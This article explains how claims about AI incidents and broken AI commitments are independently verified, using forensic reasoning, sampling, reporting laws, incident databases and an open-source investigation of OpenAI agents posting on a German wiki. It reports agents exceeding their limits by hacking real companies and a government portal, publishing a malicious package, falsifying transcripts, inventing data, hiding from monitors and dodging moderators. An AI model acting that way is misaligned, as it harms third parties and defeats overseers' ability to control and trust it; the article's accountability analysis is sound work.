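# Independent Verification of Claims About AI Incidents and Broken AI Commitments

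## What has to be proved, and what counts as independent proof

Independent verification means confirming or refuting a claim with evidence and judgement that the accused party does not control. Two kinds of claim about artificial intelligence need it. An incident claim is that an event occurred, that an AI system took part in it, and that the system caused harm or acted without permission. A compliance claim is that a company or a state kept or broke a law, treaty, contract or public promise about AI. Both are hard to settle because the accused party usually holds the best records. This is especially true for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that browse websites, run code and use accounts with little supervision. The methods of verification come from digital forensics, auditing, journalism and arms control, where rival states have checked one another's declarations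 for decades.

### The links in a claim

The sentence "this company's agent broke into that website" contains several claims, and each needs its own evidence. Adding "after promising that it couldn't happen" introduces another claim that has to be proved separately.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The event happened | The website's server logs; copied or altered files | Who or what did it |
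| An AI system took part | Reasoning text, tool commands, speed and pattern of the actions | Which system, and who ran it |
| It was this system and this operator | Account and payment records, run identifiers, the developer's own transcripts | Whether the intrusion did the damage |
| It caused the harm | A timeline from action to loss; a check of other causes | Whether any rule forbade it |
| It broke a stated rule | The text in force on that day, and whom it bound | Legal liability, which a court decides |

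A claim can be proved at one link and unproved at the next. A website's owner may be able to show that something copied a customer file without knowing whether it was a human intruder or a program. The link between system and operator is easy to overlook. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the traces that AI systems leave, and notes that some developers make a model memorise an artificial, abnormal piece of data so that they can recognise the model later. Such a mark can identify the model, but if anyone can download that model, the mark doesn't identify the person who ran it, and the investigator has to turn to contracts, payments and usage logs.

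Forensic science separates similar steps. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, distinguishes questions of source (where did this trace come from?), activity (what did the person do?) and offence (was it a crime?). Experts may give opinions on source and activity, but the court decides guilt.

The link between an AI system and harm is the most complicated one to prove. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many governments borrow, counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) builds on that definition and treats an incident as a chain of causes. In one example, an agent reads a web page, obeys instructions hidden in it, and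 sends a user's private data to a stranger. Showing that the agent sent the data does little to settle who is to blame, because the page's author tricked the agent and the developer failed to filter the input. *Towards AI Forensics* (2020) had already separated the question of whether an AI system caused an incident from why it did, and described a hypothetical attacker who resets a machine's objective afterwards to disguise what it did.

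Small doubts also add up along the chain. If each of the five links is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole claim is about 59% likely (0.9⁵).

Verification ends in a judgement on whether a claim holds. It may draw on detection, reporting, attribution and auditing, but it is distinct from each of them. Detection is noticing that something may be wrong. Reporting is telling somebody about it, and a report can be prompt, sincere and mistaken. Attribution establishes which system and which operator were behind an event, which is only part of what has to be proved. Auditing tests a company's practices against its claims or a standard, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The line between auditing and incident investigation is not firm. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) places auditing before a system's release and forensics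 after an incident, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for serious incidents to trigger audits too.

### Three questions about independence

Whether an investigation is independent depends on who chose the investigator, who controls the evidence, and who can edit the report. An inquiry can be independent in some of these respects but not others. One example is the outside investigation of the July 2026 intrusion in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, and they published the terms on which they worked.

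OpenAI chose the investigators. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had asked for the analysis, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that OpenAI set the range of dates in scope. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. Refusing a fee removes only some of the pressure on an auditor. Brundage and colleagues point out that even an auditor whose pay does not depend on the result may feel that future work or continued access depends on pleasing the client. They add that letting companies pick their own auditors has caused recurring trouble in other industries.

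OpenAI also supplied the evidence, including about 1,300 transcripts (records of single agent runs). To its credit, when the investigators raised doubts about how complete the data were, the company invited them back twice and gave them more, but it still held the archive. A party that hands over only true records can still mislead by leaving some out, which is why nuclear inspectors test a declaration for both correctness and completeness. In AI incidents, the agent under investigation may also write part of the record. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, by making one command look like another.

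OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the engagement. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* opens with a statement that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions except where noted. In a footnote, the investigators concede that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy argued that a report OpenAI could redact, written by people whose future access it controlled, was not independent in any sense.

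The inquiry meets about half of the definition of independent verification. The investigators did their own analysis, reached conclusions that were largely their own and published unflattering findings, so the commenter's "in any sense" goes too far. But the commenter is right about the leverage, because OpenAI could have withheld both the evidence and the invitation.

Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies. Arbitrators would settle disputes over redactions, and auditors would sample logs at random instead of taking what they are given. Auditors would also draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least to review the investigations. These are quite different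 jobs, because a reviewer who starts from the company's own analysis may never learn which logs it left out.

### What an investigator can see

Independence would matter less if outsiders could see everything they needed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by three levels of access and apply each level to the same invented case. A financial firm deploys an AI assistant made by another company. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Possible causes include poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the assistant's reference store, planted instructions, a model update or a weak permission check.

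White-box access gives the investigator the model's trained weights, its training data and the pipeline that produced the model. In the invented case, the model's maker has this access, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples and can claim high confidence. But white-box techniques yield indications that do not automatically amount to proof, and with large models they are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce.

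Grey-box access means access to logs, prompts, stored documents and records of the agent's actions, but not to the model itself. The financial firm has this level of access, so it can show that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that its permission checks ran as configured. This evidence narrows the possible causes and supports a finding of medium confidence, but the firm cannot inspect the model's internals to find the cause.

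An outside regulator has black-box access, so it sees only inputs, outputs and whatever else is visible externally. It can show that the assistant systematically behaved badly, but it cannot tell a fault in the model from a fault in what the model was fed, so its finding about the cause carries low confidence. It may also be examining the wrong model, because the maker can update or retire a model without notice. The regulator lacks a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties a given behaviour to the exact model version and settings behind it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this model version attestation and list it among the field's open problems.

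Nobody has yet tried the proposed scheme on a body of real investigations, and real access is patchier than its three levels suggest. Still, the investigator with white-box access is typically the model's owner, so the party best able to explain an incident is often the party accused of it. The evidence lost soonest, such as the full text in the model's context when it acted, is produced on the machines that run the system, and it usually survives only if somebody turned on logging beforehand. An outsider may see only inputs, outputs and their timing. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the investigators had roughly grey-box access, including raw reasoning text, with OpenAI's permission.

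### Weighing clues

Investigators who cannot see the cause directly have to combine clues, and there is a standard way of doing it. The likelihood ratio of a clue is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if a stated alternative is true. Multiply the odds before the clue by the ratio and the result is the odds after it:

odds after = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃ …

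Suppose that before looking at the evidence, an investigator gives odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% chance) that a certain company's agent broke into a website. The investigator then finds three clues. A newspaper quotes an unnamed employee who blames the agent, and such a quote is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. A second newspaper carries a fuller account, which is three times as likely if the claim is true. A file left on the server follows a naming pattern that the company's agents use, which is ten times as likely if the claim is true. If the clues are independent, these ratios can be multiplied together, and the odds become 60 to 9, or about 87%.

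If both newspapers instead spoke to the same employee, the second story largely repeats the first, and the two together should get a ratio of only 3. The odds fall to 30 to 9, a probability of about 77%, and the doubt rises from 13% to 23% although the published text is unchanged. The Forensic Science Regulator warns experts about this kind of double-counting.

The guidance also warns against the prosecutor's fallacy, which here would mean reading a combined ratio of 60 as showing that the claim is 60 times more likely to be true than false. If the investigator had started with odds of 1 to 99, the same independent clues would have raised the claim's probability to only 38%. Expert witnesses should therefore report the strength of their own observations and leave the overall probability to the court. They also need to compare the claim with an alternative. Saying that "the traces are consistent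 with an AI agent" carries no weight unless they also consider how often a human intruder using a script would leave the same traces.

These ratios deserve some suspicion. According to the guidance, a single observation is unlikely to have a ratio above 1,000 without a large and relevant body of data. On the guidance's suggested verbal scale, the first newspaper story, with a ratio of 2, would not help at all. The problem is worse in AI forensics, where Staeves and colleagues report that no established method of analysis exists for many of the traces investigators find. So in most AI cases the ratios are educated guesses, useful mainly because estimating them forces an investigator to name the alternative and ask which clues share a source.

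### Catching a violation by sampling

Compliance claims often raise a different problem, that of too many records to read. Suppose a company has promised that a person will approve every risky action its agents take, and an inspector checks a random sample of actions. If a fraction f of them break the promise, one check misses with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

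1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of actions are violations, 100 checks have about a 63% chance of finding at least one violation, and 300 checks have about a 95% chance. These chances are nearly the same whether the archive holds a hundred thousand actions or a hundred million.

For smaller collections, the safeguards glossary of the IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, gives a similar formula: n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where n is the number of items to check, N is the total number of items, D is the number of defective ones, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. With 1,000 items, 10 of them defective, checking 259 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one defective item. If only one is defective, the inspector has to check 950 for the same chance, so sampling is good for detecting repeated violations but nearly useless for finding a single break-in.

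The calculation also assumes that the inspector chooses the sample, that the list it is drawn from is complete, and that the inspector recognises every violation in it. If the inspector recognises only half the violations sampled, 300 checks will find at least one 78% of the time instead of 95%. If the company has left a server off the list, the calculation does not cover what happened on that server.

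### Where to set the bar

Every rule for deciding whether a violation occurred produces false alarms and missed violations, and with the same evidence, reducing one increases the other. In nuclear accounting, for example, inspectors compare the material missing from the books with ordinary measurement error. The IAEA typically treats a gap as significant when it exceeds two or three standard deviations of that error, depending on how many false alarms it will accept. A threshold of two standard deviations flags about 4.5% of balances with no real loss, and a threshold of three flags about 0.3%. But if a real loss equals three standard deviations, the higher threshold misses it half the time and the lower one about 16% of the time.

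Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. If a test gives a false alarm 1% of the time, 300 tests of a blameless company have a 95% chance of producing at least one, by the same formula that made 300 checks look so effective. An alarm is therefore a reason to check further, and the IAEA treats anomalies in its own cameras and seals this way. An anomaly does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, so inspectors verify the material itself to find out.

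The certainty needed before acting on an accusation depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a false accusation does harm A and a missed violation does harm M, acting makes sense once the probability of guilt exceeds A ÷ (A + M). William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent suffer, which implies a threshold of ten elevenths, or about 91%. Criminal courts don't use a number, but "beyond reasonable doubt" should be close to that, because a conviction can take away a person's liberty. Civil courts mostly move money between two parties and treat errors in either direction as about equally bad, so they require only "more likely than not". The company in the invented case, with a 77% probability of guilt, could lose a lawsuit but should not be convicted of a crime.

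Journalists have no fixed standard of proof. A reporter can match the wording to the evidence, for example by writing that documents point to the company without asserting that its agent was responsible. The reporter can also publish a correction later. But an error still harms the accused and may lead to a libel suit, so careful editors want documents, or a second source who did not get the story from the first.

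For a party to a treaty, acting too late can do more harm than acting on a mistaken suspicion. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn highly enriched uranium metal into finished weapon components in seven to ten days, so a government that waits for courtroom proof may get it too late to use. A mistaken request for an inspection mostly wastes money and causes some ill will, so a 20% chance of a violation can be enough to justify one. Publicly accusing the other side, or leaving the treaty, requires much more confidence.

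## Company disclosures, reporting laws and incident databases

Much of what the public knows about AI incidents in 2026 first came from companies' statements about themselves. These statements need to be checked for correctness and completeness, just as nuclear inspectors check a state's declarations.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
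| Claude model breaks into an outside system | January 2026 | 9 September | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR |
| Claude models break into three companies | From April 2026 | 30 July | Anthropic, after searching its own records |
| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki with messages | About two months, still under way in June | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June (Australian time) | 24 September | Australia's prime minister, two weeks after OpenAI told the agency |
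| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | 21 July (OpenAI's role) | OpenAI, once the intrusion was over |
| Claude model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic, then the police |

Outside researchers exposed the wiki activity on a Friday, and OpenAI acknowledged it the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In the Hugging Face case, sources quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after the threat was contained, by which time the FBI knew. In most of the other cases, the victims seem not to have known until OpenAI told them, so it could probably have kept those incidents secret.

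### The three companies, and a fourth case

OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three real companies in six of those runs. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine and fetch a hidden piece of text. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, had misunderstood each other.

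Four of those runs affected the same company, whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional firm's staff to install a software package that didn't exist, so it wrote a malicious package under that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but its reasoning then returned to the conclusion that everything was simulated. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials stolen from that scanner to get further into the company's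 infrastructure.

The third model to break in was an unreleased research model. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets, got into one company's application with well-known techniques, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, had found all three cases by the next day, sent notices on 27 July and published on 30 July. The two companies it managed to reach had not detected the activity. The disclosure was quick and fairly candid, but outsiders can check little of it because Anthropic did not name the companies. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the package, so at least that episode left a record outside Anthropic.

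The disclosure was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the first search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore discovered the gap because it was preparing for outside review, before METR had analysed those transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The result is reassuring, but Anthropic chose the archive and the search terms, and used its own model as the reviewer.

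Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the model's training to act as intended. By September, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, the company had identified two recurring problems in the models. Claude had discounted evidence that it was on the live internet and was willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. Cutting the internet connection would stop the intrusions without fixing either problem. METR is to get broad access for its own investigation, including to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident period.

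### The Medicare portal

The best account of the Australian case is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request. OpenAI had set an internal agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme.

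OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review covering "billions" of agent runs. OpenAI told the agency 29 days later, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September, and nobody noticed it until the next afternoon. OpenAI wrote that its model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had "found no evidence" that the model had reached patient records or personal information.

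Services Australia's security staff began checking OpenAI's claims on 14 September. By the next day they had confirmed that the vulnerability existed, with help from their penetration testers, who attack systems to find weaknesses. This supports OpenAI's account of how the agent got in, but establishing what the agent took requires the portal's logs or OpenAI's transcript.

The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent, and government staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in a speech at the United Nations. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", wording about as cautious as OpenAI's own. It was also unclear whether the disclosure was complete, because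 Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

### The false tip

The Philadelphia case did much less damage and was easier to confirm. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on a police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the submission in their tip records and confirmed that it was labeled as spam and had never reached investigators.

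The police records independently confirm that somebody sent the tip and that it went no further. They don't identify the sender as Claude, and the police depended on Anthropic for that link. Anthropic had little reason to invent an embarrassing story about itself, so its claim is easy to believe.

Other cases that Anthropic disclosed that week are harder to check. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds, including running commands on a server through a basic software flaw and getting around a token or fee that protected data. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names to avoid exposing weaknesses and because the organisations had asked it to. Both are decent reasons, but without the names, readers have only Anthropic's word that the impact was "minimal".

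### Claims that only their maker can check

Some incidents have no outside victim. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models, along with a procedure for disclosing more. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises them. An unreleased model had written summaries of its own work that included instructions to ignore developer messages, and OpenAI identified 27 such summaries. Models in training had tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data. Others had used an internal software store as a message board. One had searched the code-sharing site GitHub for exposed access keys, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. By 16 October the series had grown to 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

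A few of these incidents left traces outside the company, such as files that models uploaded to public hosting services. OpenAI holds all the evidence for the rest. It also controls when it publishes. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days for incidents that are "ready for disclosure" and within twelve for those that need a minor investigation, but larger investigations, generally complex cases involving third parties, can take longer. Employees who think the company has wrongly withheld something can appeal internally to senior leadership.

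Companies can also make claims about how other people use their systems. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted what it called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign run largely by AI. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty targets and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions.

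Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that let defenders search their own logs for the same attacker. The trade publication BleepingComputer reported that Anthropic had not answered its requests for technical information. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some people outside the company may have been able to check parts of its account. A day after the announcement, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

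The critics had a good point, but indicators would have settled only part of the claim. A match in a victim's logs could show that an intrusion took place and connect it to others, but the evidence for the claim that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work is in the conversations on Anthropic's servers.

### Tens of thousands of cases

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) repeated the figure but added no evidence for it.

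The incident count is weak evidence of how much harm AI systems have done. When a figure comes from unnamed sources, outsiders can't ask what counted as one incident or how many the investigators had already dismissed. Adversarial testing can also inflate the count, because testers try to provoke bad behaviour and many of the cases they log involve no harm to anyone.

Incident counts depend heavily on the unit counted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes 19 actions by models during tests at Britain's AI Security Institute, which are separate from OpenAI's 19 cases. The researchers tied all 19 actions to "a few connected behaviors". Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts yielded four incidents. Tens of thousands of cases under investigation could likewise turn out to be thousands of real intrusions or a few dozen,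 and the Axios figure isn't enough to determine which.

### Who must report

Reporting laws take some of these choices away from companies, though fewer than one might expect.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
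| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it, to the same bodies | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary; a way of showing compliance with Article 55 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk AI systems, to national market authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice waits for the high-risk rules, now due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
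| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

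The day counts come from the code, though press reports often attribute them to Article 55 itself, as Nolan (2026) does in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The new dates for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or built into regulated products, come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

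The code's "serious cybersecurity breach" category best fits the intrusions at Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and Anthropic's victims, but a company could argue that a breach wasn't serious, or that duties tied to models on the European market don't cover an unreleased model in a test. If the Medicare breach did count, and OpenAI knew enough by 12 August, its five-day deadline was 17 August. But the report would have gone to Brussels, and the code does not require a company to tell the victim. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki incident doesn't fit neatly into either of the code's main categories, security breaches and serious harm. The false tip almost certainly falls outside the code, and none of the incidents clearly involved a high-risk system under Article 73.

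California's law would have covered very few of these incidents. It defines a "critical safety incident" as a death or injury caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This part might apply to the Hugging Face agents, which covered their tracks, or to the wiki agents, which hid from monitors. However, the developer is the first to judge whether the risk was materially higher, and has an obvious interest in deciding that it was not. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events.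 New York's law, which was amended to largely follow California's definitions, was not in force when any of them happened.

The recipients' powers also differ. The European Commission, which houses the AI Office, can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines, but its enforcement powers began after all the events in the first table. Market authorities under Article 73 will also be able to investigate. California's emergency office mainly receives reports, while the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including over materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York similarly has an office that receives reports and an attorney general who can sue.

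Reporting laws do not necessarily let the public check claims about incidents. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was on time. US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

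### Why a database entry is not a finding

Incident databases are of limited use for checking such claims because they mostly collect what others have already published. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, mostly news coverage, which editors review and group into incidents. The OECD's monitor gathers news articles automatically and uses AI to separate incidents from hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by severity, cause and type of risk. None of the three normally examines server logs or interviews witnesses.

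The OECD monitor's AI-generated entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* shows this weakness. Its summary describes unauthorised access and breaches at Hugging Face and another company, Modal, but the explanation below classes the event as a hazard because there is "no indication of realized harm". Another entry, *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), covers a laboratory study that caused no real-world harm. It may belong in a collection of hazards, but anyone who measures harm by counting entries will include it. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

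MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tests how well language models classify AI incidents. Two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents under five schemes, then resolved their differences, and the researchers compared eight models' classifications with the agreed answers. For ordered ratings, they used a score that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two experts' agreement with each other was only 0.31 on severity of harm and 0.56 on risk level under the EU AI Act.

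Several models matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on three schemes, including severity. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the team added five clarifications to the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five schemes. It was also the most consistent model when classifying the same incident three times, averaging 94%, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

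These results are encouraging, but the trial was very small. With ten incidents, one changed answer moves some of the scores by ten percentage points. The team also tested its revised instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to revise them. It plans a larger study with some incidents held back. A larger sample still wouldn't make the tracker a form of verification, because the reviewers were told to use only the reports they were given. Perfect agreement would show only that they had interpreted those reports the same way.

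## Traces on the public internet

When a company's AI agent posts on a public website, it leaves evidence outside the company. In September 2026, four researchers used such records to expose an incident that OpenAI had kept to itself. Their work was an open-source investigation, which uses only material anyone can lawfully obtain, such as web pages, public logs, images and registers.

### From a web page to a finding

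The best-known guide to this work is the Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2020. It is mainly for investigators of war crimes and human rights abuses who need online videos and posts to stand up in court. Its advice can be summarized in five steps.

| Step | What the investigator does | What it guards against |
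|---|---|---|
| Find | Searches systematically and keeps a note of the searches | Noticing only what fits the first suspicion |
| Preserve | Saves the page with its address, code and time of capture, and computes a hash | Deletion, and later claims of tampering |
| Authenticate | Checks the poster, the content and the technical data | Forgeries, and real material with a false date or origin |
| Corroborate | Looks for evidence with a separate origin | One mistake that many people repeat |
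| State confidence | Words the finding to fit the evidence and names the gaps | Readers who take a guess for a fact |

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single letter of the file changes the hash, so a matching hash years later shows that nobody has altered the saved copy. Authentication is a separate step because a matching hash does not show that the page was genuine when the investigator saved it.

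### The German wiki

After the Hugging Face intrusion, the researchers searched the open internet for other AI agents. According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of site agents might be able to write on. Its suggestions included early wikis, and the search led to DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki. Apart from the agents' edits, the wiki had received only 20 in the previous decade. On 4 September, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 2026) reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DseWiki.

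The agents were answering timed research questions, usually five in a row, and were supposed to read the web without writing on it. In one task, an agent had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question and then had to wait 43 minutes and 30 seconds for the next. The agents used the wiki to ask one another for answers and pool their results. The researchers could not tell whether the exercise was part of training or testing.

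| Date in 2026 | What the public records show |
|---|---|
| 11 May | First attempted edit, on a different public wiki |
| 24 May | First successful post on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and cleans up |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, and about 13,000 edits follow within a week |
| 21 June | First visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI |
| 22 June | The edits stop |
| 26 June | 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki |
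| 1–2 July | A last burst of edits, on another topic |

The posts are good evidence that AI systems wrote them. The posters made thirteen thousand edits in a week, an average of one every 47 seconds, which is too fast for a few hobbyists. A simple script could edit that fast, but these posters also answered one another and adapted to events. One noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer.

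Preserving the evidence was easier than usual because DseWiki keeps every edit longer than 64 characters, even after a moderator deletes the page. The researchers rebuilt most of the deleted pages from this history. Another wiki the agents used, Fractal, keeps only edits longer than 100 characters, and a few pages are permanently lost.

The researchers also put their own copy of the data online, and Willison turned it into a searchable database the same day, so anyone can recount the posts and check the dates. To protect privacy, the copy contains only posts that the researchers attributed to agents, along with the moderators' deletions. Anyone who suspects that the researchers mistook a person for an agent would have to check the wiki itself.

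### Whose agents were they?

The most obvious clue was the agents' names. They used about 3,700, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Nolan reported that roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher and OAIResearchMar26.

Anyone can type such a name. People posing as bots wrote many of the most dramatic posts on Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, according to the MIT Technology Review findings summarised in Particle.news' *Moltbook’s AI Illusion Falters as Probe Finds Viral Posts Were Human-Written*. An honest agent can also be wrong about its origins, since models from other developers sometimes claim to be ChatGPT after training on text that ChatGPT produced. However, a hoax on DseWiki would have been odd, because someone would have had to write thousands of tedious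 posts about research questions on a site almost nobody read, then wait for months without drawing attention to them. The names were therefore some evidence of the posts' origins, mainly because so many appeared on such an obscure site.

The second clue was that edits came from internet addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. This was weak evidence that OpenAI was involved, because Azure rents computers to a huge number of customers and a hoaxer could get such an address for a few dollars. Some of the agents' traffic also came through Amazon's cloud, the hosting company DigitalOcean and Tor, a network that hides its users' locations.

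The researchers also saw page fetches from addresses that OpenAI lists for its web tool. A program can easily claim to be OpenAI's tool in the label it sends with each request, but it can't easily receive a page at an address it doesn't control. The fetches therefore almost certainly came from OpenAI's systems, but that doesn't show who caused them. According to OpenAI's documentation, its ChatGPT-User tool may visit a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question, so anybody with a ChatGPT account can send OpenAI's computers to a website. Ullrich (2024), in *OpenAI Scans for Honeypots*, raised a similar worry, asking whether somebody was abusing an OpenAI feature to produce scans that were hitting decoy servers.

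Fetches by OpenAI are also very common, so finding one in a website's log is little reason for suspicion. Akamai, which delivers web traffic for many large sites, found that OpenAI accounted for 42.4% of AI-bot requests to its customers, more than twice the share of the next company.

Visits from OpenAI's blocks of IP addresses were much harder to explain away. Public registers record which organisation holds each block, and faking a visit would require control of a machine inside the company's network. The researchers could see these visits only because the wiki publishes its visitors' addresses, which few sites do. The first visit came on 21 June. On 26 June the wiki recorded 33 OpenAI-related addresses, which accounted for 30% of all the activity that the researchers attribute to individuals at OpenAI.

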